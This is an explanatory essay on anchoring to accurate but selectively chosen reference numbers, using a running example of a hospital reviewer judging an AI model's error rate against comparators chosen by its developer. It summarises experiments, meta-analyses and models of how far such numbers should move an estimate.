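# Anchoring on accurate but strategically chosen reference numbers

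## What it means to anchor on a true number

Anchoring, or the anchoring effect, is the shift of a person's numerical judgment toward a number they encountered beforehand, called the anchor. Psychologists have mostly studied arbitrary anchors, such as the result of a dice roll, which carry no information about the quantity being judged. In ordinary life, people more often encounter informative anchors, which have some bearing on the question, such as the price a house sold for five years ago. These numbers can be true, and the person quoting them has often chosen them from several.

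A hospital reviewer must decide whether a new AI model makes few enough errors to go into use. Trials on a small number of cases suggest an error rate of about 3%. The developer's summary gives only one other figure, the 8% error rate of an older, worse model. That figure is correct and concerns the same task, and it makes 3% look good. If the developer had instead quoted a rival model with a 2% error rate, the same 3% would have looked poor. The older model is the comparator, the case whose figure is set beside the one being judged. The developer's choice of comparator may settle the reviewer's decision, even though nobody has lied.

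### The two-question experiment

In the standard anchoring experiment, subjects answer two questions about one quantity. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the design in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from the number. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

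Chapman and Johnson (2000) explain in *Incorporating the Irrelevant* that the comparison question is meant to make sure every subject attends to the anchor and compares it with the quantity in question.

Researchers express the size of the movement as an anchoring index, the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between their anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

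An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. At 0.36, the estimates differed by about 3.6 points for every ten points between the numbers on the wheel.

The index does not show which of the two anchors moved the estimates. Finding out requires a group that never saw an anchor. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore first asked a calibration group to estimate each quantity without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors. For the length of the Mississippi River, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 miles after the high one. Both anchors moved the median, the low one by 500 miles and the high one by 700.

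Researchers still disagree about why a number has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Chapman and Johnson saw only limited evidence for that and preferred an account in which the anchor brings matching information to mind. They cite an experiment in which Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether Germany's mean annual temperature was above or below 5°C, or above or below 20°C. Those asked about 5°C were then quicker to recognise words such as "snow", while those asked about 20°C were quicker to recognise words such as "sun". More recently, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, reported results that fitted the adjustment account better than the one about matching information.

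The evidence for anchoring in general is now stronger than the evidence for the wheel result. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and it stays large after a correction for publication bias. The effect shrinks, perhaps to nothing, when the anchor is a random number, but that exception doesn't apply to the hospital reviewer, whose 8% was not random.

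### Four properties of a quoted number

It is easy to check that a quoted number is true and then to credit it with other merits. Four properties need separating.

A number can be accurate, meaning that it matches the facts, without having much relevance to the quantity that someone has to judge. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone who has inherited an antique chair and remembers a television programme in which a loosely similar chair was worth many thousands of dollars. The price was real, but it depended on the designer's signature, which the inherited chair lacks. An owner who starts from that price and makes too little allowance for the missing signature will overvalue the chair.

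A number is representative if it is typical of the figures the speaker could have quoted. Suppose the developer in the hospital case has results for five earlier models on the same test, with error rates of 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 2.5% and 8%. The 8% is accurate, so a fact-checker would find no error in the developer's sentence. It is also relevant, because it comes from a comparable model doing the same work. But it is four times the median, so it isn't representative. At about 3%, the new model appears to be worse than four of the five earlier models, but a reviewer who sees only the 8% will think the new model is an improvement.

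The remaining property is strategic choice, which means picking which true figure to quote for its effect on the reviewer's judgment. Strategic choice often produces unrepresentative numbers, but either can occur without the other. A busy clerk with no stake in the outcome may quote the 8% because that file was on top. A developer whose new model beats all its predecessors may quote the median for selfish reasons without misleading anyone.

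Strategic choice matters because listeners draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to mention a number. Chapman and Johnson raise this as a nuisance in laboratory work, because subjects may reason that the experimenter would not have mentioned the anchor unless it were informative. That inference is sound between people who are trying to help each other, but a speaker with a stake in the outcome can exploit it.

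### When movement toward an anchor is reasonable

The spin of a wheel has no connection with the membership of the United Nations, so it should not change the estimate, and the whole 0.36 counts as error. Chapman and Johnson give this as one reason experimenters favour uninformative anchors, because any influence from them is clearly a bias.

That shortcut doesn't work when the anchor is informative. The hospital reviewer has trial results from only a few cases, and the older model may share much of its design with the new one, so the older model's 8% is weak evidence that the new model's true rate is somewhat above 3%. The warranted weight is the fraction of the distance to the anchor that the estimate should move if the reviewer uses the anchor's information correctly. It depends on how good the reviewer's other evidence is and how similar the two models are. If the warranted weight is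 one tenth, the estimate should rise by a tenth of the five percentage points between 3% and 8%, to 3.5%. If the reviewer instead ends up at 5%, half a point of the increase is justified and the other one and a half points are excess pull.

The same difficulty affects some well-known findings. In one experiment, researchers varied the listing price in a packet of information about a house, and estate agents' valuations rose and fell with that price. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) called this "not surprising" because sellers do not choose listing prices at random and often base them on appraised values.

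*Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies this point to laboratory experiments. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked some of their subjects whether Mount Everest, which is about 29,000 feet tall, was taller than 2,000 feet. People who expect questions to contain sensible numbers will lower their estimates after hearing that figure. If the anchors had been closer to the truth, the same habit would have improved the estimates. The essay adds that anchors had a huge effect on guesses about the number of babies born per day, which most people have no idea about, and a small effect on guesses about the distance from San Francisco to New York. Someone who weighed evidence properly would also rely more on a hint when they knew less.

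This defence has some merit. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, less diagnostic anchors had smaller effects, so people do seem to discount poor information. But they may not discount it enough, and a smaller effect can still be too large. The defence also depends on an assumption about how the questioner picked the number, which strategic choice violates. A reviewer who assumes the 8% is typical of earlier models will go wrong even if their arithmetic is correct. An anchor can therefore have too much influence either because a person gives the number more weight than they themselves think it deserves, or because they misjudge how it was chosen.

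Showing that people moved toward a true number therefore doesn't show that they made a mistake. The researcher must also show that they moved too far. One way is to give two groups the same information in a different order. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and gave a median of 512. The first few steps of either multiplication yield a true and relevant number, but both products equal 40,320, so the information can't justify the gap. Most real decisions don't allow such a clean test. For a past sale price or an old error rate, the researcher has to work out how much weight the number warrants and compare that with the weight people gave it.

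### Two routes from a comparator to a threshold

An oversight threshold is the level of risk, error or performance at which an overseer approves, blocks, investigates or adds safeguards. For the hospital reviewer, it is the error rate, perhaps never written down, above which the model does not go into use. A comparator can affect the outcome by changing either the reviewer's estimate of the error rate or the threshold itself.

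Bless and Schwarz (2010) provide a general basis for separating these routes. They say that a person evaluating something needs a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with, and that context can alter either one. Chapman and Johnson make a related distinction between anchors, which pull estimates closer, and reference points, which push evaluations away. For example, a lower reference point makes a salary seem better, and a 3% error rate seems better beside 8%.

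Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, try to predict which of the two will happen. In their account, people who are unsure how to turn the facts of a decision into an answer use comparison points as information. Decisions then move away from comparison points for the inputs, such as a typical hourly wage, and toward comparison points for the output, such as typical daily earnings. By this account, the reviewer would choose lighter safeguards for the new model after seeing a high error rate for the older one, and heavier safeguards after learning that the older one had heavy safeguards.

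In the hospital case, the two routes work against each other. Suppose that, without hearing the 8% figure, the reviewer would estimate the error rate at 3% and accept no more than 2%, so the model would fail. If the developer quotes the 8% and the reviewer's estimate moves a tenth of the way toward it, the estimate rises to 3.5%, which hurts the developer. But if the highest rate the reviewer would accept also moves a third of the way toward 8%, it rises from 2% to 4%, and the model passes.

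The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write *e* for the estimate, *T* for the threshold and *c* for the comparator's rate, and let the estimate move a share *a* of the way to *c* and the threshold a share *b*. The margin by which the model passes is then

(*T* − *e*) + *b*(*c* − *T*) − *a*(*c* − *e*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this reduces to (1 − *a*)(*T* − *e*). The margin shrinks but keeps its sign, so the decision stays the same. A comparator can change the decision only when *a* and *b* differ. Where the developer has measured the error rate precisely, a comparator with a high error rate can shift the threshold while barely affecting the estimate. Where the reviewer holds a firm limit but has only a rough idea of the error rate, a developer who wants approval does better to quote a low figure, such as the error rate of an excellent model with a similar design.

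An anchor may shift an estimate a lot without changing the decision. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) had doctors estimate the chance that a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The estimates averaged 23% after a low anchor and 53% after a high one, but the doctors' choices of treatment did not differ between the groups. One possible explanation is that doctors treat whenever the probability is above some threshold. A doctor whose threshold was 10%, for example, would treat at both 23% and 53%.

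The threshold can also move even if the reviewer is immune to anchoring. Some overseers limit marginal risk, the risk that a new AI model adds relative to a stated baseline. Whoever chooses that baseline also chooses how much total risk the limit allows.

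## How far a true number should move an estimate

The hospital example assumed a warranted weight of one tenth. A reviewer who can say how uncertain each piece of evidence is can calculate the weight instead.

### Weighing a comparator against other evidence

Suppose a reviewer's own tests put a new AI model's fault rate at *x*, and somebody then quotes the rate *r* of an earlier model. Both numbers are imperfect guides to the new model's true rate, because the tests covered a limited number of tasks and the earlier model is a different model. Statisticians express the reliability of a guide as its precision, which is one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the errors in the two guides are independent and follow normal distributions, the best estimate is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its precision:

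estimate = (1 − *w*∗) × *x* + *w*∗ × *r*

*w*∗ = precision of *r* / (precision of *x* + precision of *r*)

Here *w*∗ is the warranted weight. Suppose the tests give an estimate of 10 faults per 1,000 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2. The earlier model had 20 faults per 1,000, and models of this kind differ from one another with a standard deviation of 4. The precisions are 1/4 = 0.25 for the tests and 1/16 = 0.0625 for the earlier model, so *w*∗ is 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2. The reviewer should move the estimate a fifth of the way from 10 to 20, to 12.

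Checking that the 20 is accurate makes little difference to this answer. The calculation already treats the 20 as exact. If the earlier model's testers had instead measured it with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of *r* as a guide to the new model would rise from 16 to 17, and the warranted weight would fall from 0.2 to 0.19. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the difference between the two models, which fact-checking can't reduce.

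The quality of the reviewer's own tests matters far more. If their standard deviation were 4 instead of 2, the tests would be no better a guide than the earlier model, so the earlier model's number would warrant a weight of 0.5 and the best estimate would be 15. With four times as many test tasks, the standard deviation would fall from 2 to 1, the weight to about 0.06 and the estimate to 10.6. A reviewer whose own tests are imprecise should therefore move a long way toward a true comparator.

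The rule assumes that the new model is as likely to be worse than the earlier one as better. If each generation usually has 5 fewer faults than the last, the reviewer should first subtract 5 from the 20, which makes the estimate 11. The rule also assumes that the errors in the two figures are independent. If both figures came from the same flawed set of test tasks, the earlier model's figure would add less new information and should get a weight below 0.2.

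### Measuring excess pull

Write *w* for the weight the reviewer actually uses. The excess pull is then

excess pull = (*w* − *w*∗) × (*r* − *x*)

A reviewer who gives the earlier model a weight of 0.5 estimates 15 faults per 1,000 tasks. The excess over the estimate with a weight of 0.2 is (0.5 − 0.2) × (20 − 10) = 3 faults per 1,000 tasks.

Giving a number too much weight can be worse than never hearing it. Over many cases like this one, a reviewer who ignored the comparator would have an average squared error of 4, the variance of the tests alone. Using the warranted weight would reduce that to 3.2. At a weight of 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 5. The break-even weight is twice the warranted one, or 0.4 here. Above that, a true and relevant figure makes the reviewer's estimates worse on average, even if nobody picked it for effect.

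Giving the comparator too little weight is also an error. A reviewer who ignores it and estimates 10 has an excess pull of −2. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* treats many known biases as giving information too much or too little weight. It attributes anchoring to excessive reliance on earlier knowledge or initial beliefs. It attributes base-rate neglect, in which people disregard how common something is in general, to excessive reliance on vivid evidence about the case at hand. Advice to ignore all comparators could therefore replace one bias with the other.

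To measure *w*, a researcher needs to know what a person thought before seeing the anchor. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, participants first estimated quantities such as the number of babies born per day in France without an anchor. The researchers then multiplied each person's answer by a preset factor between 0.2 and 1.8 and used the result as the anchor in a standard anchoring experiment, where the person estimated again. The weight *w* is the shift from the first estimate to the second, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the anchor.

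Those anchors were arbitrary, so the whole shift was excess. For a true comparator, the researcher must also subtract *w*∗, which depends on a judgment about how much the cases differ. If models of this kind differed with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 4, a weight of 0.5 would be correct and the excess pull of 3 would disappear. Two people who agree on every figure in the example could therefore still disagree about whether the reviewer was biased. In art auctions, which have long price records, economists have used a regression to isolate the excess.

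### When someone chooses which figure to quote

Now suppose five earlier models have accurate fault rates on record, and a rival company that wants the new model blocked quotes the highest. For simplicity, assume that the five rates are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and that the reviewer's tests again give 10, which is also the new model's true rate. A typical past rate would not change the reviewer's estimate.

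The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the quoted figure will average 10 + 1.163 × 4, or about 14.65. A reviewer who assumes it is typical and gives it a weight of 0.2 will overestimate the fault rate by about 0.93 on average. At a weight of 0.5, the error is about 2.33. If the developer quoted the lowest figure instead, to lower the estimate, that figure would average about 5.35 and the reviewer would underestimate the rate by the same amounts.

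A short formula separates the effect of selection from the effect of excess weight. Write *b* for the average gap between the chosen figure and a typical one, here 4.65. The average error is

*w* × *b* = *w*∗ × *b* + (*w* − *w*∗) × *b*

In the example, selection contributes 0.93 at the correct weight and the excess weight adds 1.40, for a total of 2.33. These two separate errors multiply, so a reviewer who uses two and a half times the warranted weight has two and a half times the error from any selection. If nobody selects the figures, *b* is zero, and the excess weight makes the reviewer's estimates more erratic without pushing them in a consistent direction.

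The damage also grows with the number of true figures available to the speaker:

| True figures to choose from | Average of the highest | Average error at weight 0.2 | Average error at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.26 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 14.65 | 0.93 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 17.47 | 1.49 | 3.73 |
| 100 | 20.03 | 2.01 | 5.02 |

A speaker with 20 figures has a 99% chance of holding at least one within a single fault of the true rate, and so almost always has a fair comparator available. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, analysed this situation as a game in which a sender picks one true signal to pass on and a receiver acts on it. They showed that a sender with many signals will essentially send the lowest or the highest, even though she very probably has one that would almost perfectly reveal the truth. When extreme signals are common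 enough, the receiver may do better with a poorly informed sender who shares the receiver's preferences than with an expert who doesn't, because the expert also has more extreme examples to choose from. If the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing signals, she will generally report the most representative one.

A reader who knows the selection rule can correct for it. A reviewer told that 14.65 is the highest of five subtracts 4.65 to get 10. This corrected figure is a better guide than a randomly chosen one because the highest of five draws varies less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 instead of 4, so it warrants a weight of about 0.36 instead of 0.2. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves more generally that selection always helps the decision maker for some distributions of the data, including normal errors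 around an unknown value, and always harms the decision maker for others. An earlier draft (2018) states the condition that matters here, that the reader anticipates the selection.

In practice the reader seldom knows how many figures the speaker had to choose from. If the reviewer corrects for five when the rival had 20, the corrected figure is still about 2.8 too high. At a weight of 0.36, that makes the estimate about 1.0 too high. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data (2022)* examines a related case, in which a sender leaves out parts of a dataset and reports the rest. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim an inflated result and supply enough data to resemble what that result would produce. Even an honest report becomes harder to interpret, because the receiver can't verify what the sender omitted or how much the sender saw.

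Discounting every quoted number as though an advocate had picked it is not a safe default either. If a clerk with no stake in the matter quotes a typical figure of 10, and the reviewer assumes it is the highest of five, the reviewer corrects it to 5.35, gives the corrected figure a weight of 0.36 and ends up about 1.7 too low. That error is larger than the 0.93 made by the trusting reviewer who met the rival.

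Many people seem to trust strategically chosen numbers too much. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* reports experiments modelled on news sources that share only some of their information. A substantial fraction of participants estimated the whole population's average by averaging only what they saw. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a game based on Di Tillio and colleagues' theory, in which a researcher could manipulate a sample to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

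### Reading a quoted number as a hint

Trust is often sensible, though. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to say what they know to be true, keep to what is relevant, and give as much information as the listener needs and no more. These expectations, which he called maxims, make a speaker's choice of number informative.

The precision rule can account for this. Suppose a cooperative colleague looks through the earlier models and quotes the one most like the new model. The two are then closer than a random pair would be. If the standard deviation of their difference is 2 instead of 4, the comparator is as good a guide as the reviewer's tests, so the warranted weight is 0.5 and the right estimate after hearing 20 is 15. In the earlier case, 15 was too high by 3. Whether 15 is an error may therefore depend on why the speaker mentioned the 20.

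*The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) tested whether people read numbers this way. Its 112 online participants were told that a DVD drive retailed for either $30 or $29.75, and guessed what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, the average guess was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. Other participants were told that a computer program had calculated the same prices as averages across three shops. Their guesses averaged $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, not a reliable difference. Precision mattered only when a person had chosen the number. The round price had about the same influence from either source, so the experiment is better evidence of how people read extra digits than of why they start from a price at all.

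Zhang and Schwarz's basketball experiments show that a hint can also move an estimate away from the quoted number. The researchers told some students that LeBron James, fifth in a ranking of 110 players, made about 50% of his shots, and then asked about Carmelo Anthony, who was 108th. These students guessed about 33% for Anthony, while students who heard nothing about James guessed 42%. Those who knew James's figure seem to have reasoned that a player ranked so far below him must be much worse. Whether they heard 50% or 50.2% made no reliable difference, though precision did matter when the researchers asked another group about the eighth-ranked player.

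The inference from a hint fails when the speaker isn't cooperating. A rival who quotes the highest of five fault rates tells the truth and stays on the subject, but withholds the other four, which the reviewer needed. Confirming that the figure is accurate tests only whether the rival met the expectation of truthfulness, which a careful advocate has the least reason to violate.

People do adjust when they notice the problem. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* that consumers had more confidence in estimates expressed in finer units, such as days instead of years. The effect disappeared when consumers doubted that the communicator was following the norms of cooperative conversation. But this finding concerns the extra trust people place in fine-grained figures, and a reader who doubts a figure's precision may still use it as a starting point. Zhang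 and Schwarz cite research that found anchoring effects, though smaller ones, even when the anchor had no conversational link to the question. Suspicion may therefore reduce the excess weight a reviewer gives the number without eliminating it.

### Anchoring as a reasonable use of limited time

Another defence of anchoring is that, although estimates end up too close to the anchor, they can still be the best a person can do, because more thinking takes time and brings smaller and smaller improvements. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) proposed an early version in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2017) developed it into a model that reproduced ten known anchoring phenomena in simulations.

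The model is a precise version of the older idea that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. A person begins at the anchor and considers a small random change. If the new value is more plausible given what they know, they accept it. If it is less plausible, they accept it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by the old value's. They then repeat the process. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, for calculations too hard to do exactly. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the result.

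Each step of adjustment takes the same amount of time, but the expected error shrinks by a roughly constant proportion per step, so early steps help a great deal and later ones very little. If each step leaves a share *k* of the distance, the anchor still has a weight of about *k* to the power *t* after *t* steps. The best policy is to stop when the next step would improve accuracy by less than the time is worth. For a wide range of values placed on time, that point comes well before the anchor's influence has gone.

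Apply this to the reviewer who hears 20 when the right answer, after weighing all the evidence, is 12. If the reviewer starts at 20 and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, the average estimate is 15.3 after four steps and 12.9 after ten. Suppose that a step costs the reviewer as much as an error of 0.75 faults. The fourth step is worth taking, because it reduces the expected error by 0.82, but the fifth would reduce it by only 0.66. The reviewer stops at 15.3. If a step cost only 0.2, it would pay to continue to the tenth. (This simplified version counts only the average error and leaves out the random scatter around it.)

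The excess pull is therefore compatible with the precision rule. The rule gives the answer a person would reach with unlimited time, and the model explains why someone might reasonably stop before reaching it. The total weight on the comparator becomes *w*∗ + (1 − *w*∗) × *k*ᵗ, where the second term is the excess.

The model predicts that people will adjust further when errors are penalized and less when thinking time is penalized. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this with a game about bus delays. Participants saw a timetable, examples of past departures and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, then predicted when the passenger would leave. Before each prediction, they said whether the departure would come before or after a stated time, which served as the anchor. Participants could exchange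 points for money, and in some rounds they lost points for errors or for time spent thinking. Predictions covered 44% of the distance from the apparent starting point to the actual departure when only errors were penalized, and 24.5% when only time was penalized.

That pattern supports the claim that people adapt their effort to the costs, but the percentages overstate the anchor's effect. Bus delays are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have fallen short of the full distance. The high and low anchors moved the average prediction by only about two minutes, from 10.0 to 12.1. In the sample scenario, the two buses, and so the two anchors, were 20 minutes apart, which implies an anchoring index of about 0.1. The study also used only two levels of each cost, so it can't show whether people adjust their effort gradually, as the model requires, or just switch between a quick mode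 and a careful one.

Even if the model is right, it justifies only the decision to stop adjusting, not the choice of starting point. Lieder and colleagues argue that starting from a number somebody mentions usually makes sense, because speakers tend to be cooperative and one's own first guess may be worse. When people dated the defeat of Attila the Hun (AD 451) without an anchor, their average answer was about AD 953, and the anchors in that experiment were usually closer to the truth. But Lieder and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people choose anchors rationally.

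Letting an interested party choose the comparators undermines both parts of this argument. If comparators come from neutral sources, some will be too high and others too low, and the errors from stopping early will partly cancel over many reviews. But a company that always picks the figure that suits it moves every estimate in the same direction. The best stopping point in the model also depends on the mix of problems a person usually faces. A reviewer who has learned from working with helpful colleagues to stop after four steps will stop too early when advocates supply starting points that are further from the truth.

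In the model, the person who spends time thinking also suffers from the mistakes. A hospital reviewer spends the time, but patients suffer most of the harm from an underestimated fault rate. At 0.75 faults per step, stopping after four steps may be right for the reviewer. Counting the harm to patients could make the time for each step matter less by comparison and justify ten steps. Lieder and colleagues suggest that anchoring reflects the best trade-off "when errors are benign", which they think is true of most laboratory tasks, but errors are not benign when deciding whether to put a faulty medical system into use.

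A company can exploit the same trade-off by limiting the reviewer's time, for example by sending its figures shortly before a deadline. It can also choose a comparator that is extreme but hard to dismiss. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which anchors had less effect, or none, when people found them implausible. A reviewer is less likely to find a documented figure from an earlier model implausible, because they can look it up and confirm it.

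## Laboratory experiments with informative and arbitrary anchors

Psychologists have tested whether people use anchors purely as evidence by varying how much reason participants have to consider a number informative. If people did use anchors this way, an arbitrary number would not change their estimates, and an informative one would change them in proportion to the information it provided.

### Experiments that vary relevance

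Sentencing studies show that an anchor from a poor source can have a large effect. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Although the prosecutor was a computer science student with no legal expertise, the higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer. The anchoring index was about 0.35, close to the figure for the wheel of fortune. Such results seemed to support an earlier view that relevance makes no difference, but researchers must test both poor and better sources to learn whether better ones have a larger effect.

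Glöckner and Englich (2015), in *When Relevance Matters*, compared relevant and irrelevant anchors in two studies of sentencing decisions. They had reason to doubt the earlier view, because research had found that people combining several clues are highly sensitive to how valid each one is. High anchors consistently influenced sentences more when they were relevant, meaning that they gave partly valid information about the case. The second study also included low anchors, for which relevance made no difference. If this asymmetry is real, people consider a number's relevance more carefully when it would raise their judgment than when it would lower it, but two studies are not enough to establish that.

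A larger effect for relevant anchors also doesn't show whether, or by how much, people overweight them. Suppose people give an irrelevant anchor a weight of 0.2 and a relevant one a weight of 0.35. If the relevant anchor should get 0.15, people overweight both anchors by 0.2. If it should get 0.35, they weight it correctly and err only with the irrelevant one.

More recent experiments have produced mixed results on whether an anchor's relevance matters. Mayer and Rebholz, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 567 participants. They trained some participants to become experts at a perceptual estimation task, then varied the relevance and extremity of the anchors. Anchors affected trained participants less than untrained ones, and extreme anchors had larger effects than moderate ones. Both experiments were inconclusive about relevance.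 The larger *Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found smaller effects for less diagnostic anchors, and its exploratory analyses identified diagnosticity and extremity as the most important factors for future research. Relevance therefore probably matters, but its effect is probably too small to show up in every experiment.

### Three explanations

Psychologists have three main explanations of anchoring, which differ in what they imply about experts.

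The insufficient adjustment account is the oldest explanation of anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. A person first checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they move away from it, checking as they go, until they reach a value that seems plausible. Because a range of values around the truth seems plausible, people who start too high stop near the top of the range, and people who start too low stop near the bottom.

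Suppose a novice considers any fault rate from 6 to 18 per 1,000 tasks plausible, while an expert considers only 10 to 14 plausible. If each adjusts from the anchor only until reaching a plausible value, the novice estimates 18 and the expert 14 after an anchor of 30. After an anchor of 2, they estimate 6 and 10. The anchoring index, which is the difference between a person's two estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, is 12/28, or 0.43, for the novice and 4/28, or 0.14, for the expert. A relevant anchor should have more effect than an arbitrary one because it gives people a reason to extend their plausible range toward it.

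Chapman and Johnson preferred the selective accessibility account, in which an anchor brings matching information to mind. Bahník and Strack (2016) explain in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* that this information is then more likely to form the basis of the estimate. For example, a person who is asked whether a system has more or fewer than 30 faults per 1,000 tasks considers the possibility that it has 30 and remembers occasions when it failed. Those failures are still fresh in the person's mind when they give their own estimate. A relevant anchor should bring more of this information to mind. Expertise offers no obvious protection, because experts know more facts of every kind, including facts that fit the anchor.

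According to Frederick and Mochon's 2012 scale distortion account, an anchor changes how people use numbers but not what they believe about the quantity. After someone has considered 30 faults, 12 seems a small number. If they believe the system's fault rate is moderate, they may now say 16 to express that belief. An expert who is used to putting numbers on fault rates should be harder to influence. The anchor must be relevant at least in being on the same scale, so a price of $30 should not distort an estimate of faults.

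On the scale distortion account, an anchor can raise a reviewer's estimate from 12 to 16 without changing their opinion of the system. The reviewer would then fail the system against a written limit of 15. If the reviewer also chose the limit after hearing the anchor, the distortion might raise both numbers by a similar proportion, and the decision would stay the same.

Mayer and Rebholz argue that all three accounts predict larger effects for relevant anchors and for extreme ones, so expertise is a better way to test between them. Their results did not clearly support any account, but they fitted selective accessibility less well than scale distortion or the version of insufficient adjustment with a plausible range. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as already falsified, citing failed replications and an experiment in which anchors did not bring matching examples to mind.

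Extreme anchors can have a larger effect on estimates without people giving them more weight. In the example, anchors of 8 and 16 both fall within the novice's plausible range, so the novice accepts them as they are. The estimates differ by 8, and the anchoring index is 1. Anchors of 2 and 30 produce estimates that differ by 12, but the index is only 0.43. An advocate with several true figures to choose from may therefore gain most from an extreme one, even if people discount it heavily.

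### Does more time reduce the effect?

If people move steadily away from an anchor until they reach a plausible value, interrupting them early should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants.

In two experiments, a time limit did not detectably change the effect of anchors. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were about half or twice the true length. Half the participants had no time limit. The others had about two minutes to work through a list of 30 rivers, of which the researchers analysed the first six. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it, and this 122 km difference could be due to chance. In the second, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's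 original set, such as the top speed of a house cat. The time limit reduced the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but the anchors had a similarly large effect in both groups.

The remaining two studies are weaker evidence because neither showed the usual anchoring effect. When 290 people marked the distances between European cities on a line, higher anchors led to lower estimates. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter, the anchors had no reliable effect. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

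Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the insufficient adjustment account is wrong. They suggest that people may adjust back and forth, so extra time wouldn't necessarily take them further from the anchor. The results are also hard to reconcile with the rational account of Lieder and colleagues, which predicts stronger anchoring when time is costly. Defenders of either account could reply that people under time pressure adjust faster instead of stopping earlier, which Röseler and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Still, these experiments offer little support for the idea that a reviewer can escape a comparator's influence simply by thinking for longer.

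### Average effects across many experiments

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, includes 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*; 95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If estimates are normally distributed, a random person from the high-anchor group has about a 72% chance of giving a higher estimate than one from the low-anchor group.

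Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, but *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of their paper, reported that correcting for it reduced the average effect only slightly. Results varied a great deal around that average, and about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

Random numbers had small effects or none, and so did numbers from a different dimension, such as a percentage shown before a price, and incidental numbers that nobody asked people to consider. In one experiment on incidental numbers, people said how much they would pay for a meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97. The website Replication Index concludes that studies of incidental anchors suffer from publication bias, so the published effects may be too large. These last two findings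 don't apply to an earlier AI model's error rate in a developer's summary, because that rate is on the same scale as the reviewer's estimate and the developer has deliberately drawn attention to it.

Schley and Weingarten also found smaller effects when experimenters paid for accuracy or told people whether the true answer was above or below the anchor. But they were comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. The *Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which tested these factors experimentally, found little or no benefit from either.

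Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, found a smaller average effect on how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Their meta-analysis covers 53 studies from 24 articles. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated value was 0.267, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.194 to 0.338. A standard conversion gives a *g* of roughly 0.55, about two thirds of Schley and Weingarten's figure. Early studies reported larger effects than later ones. They found no statistically significant sign of publication bias, but warn that some small studies with weak effects may be missing.

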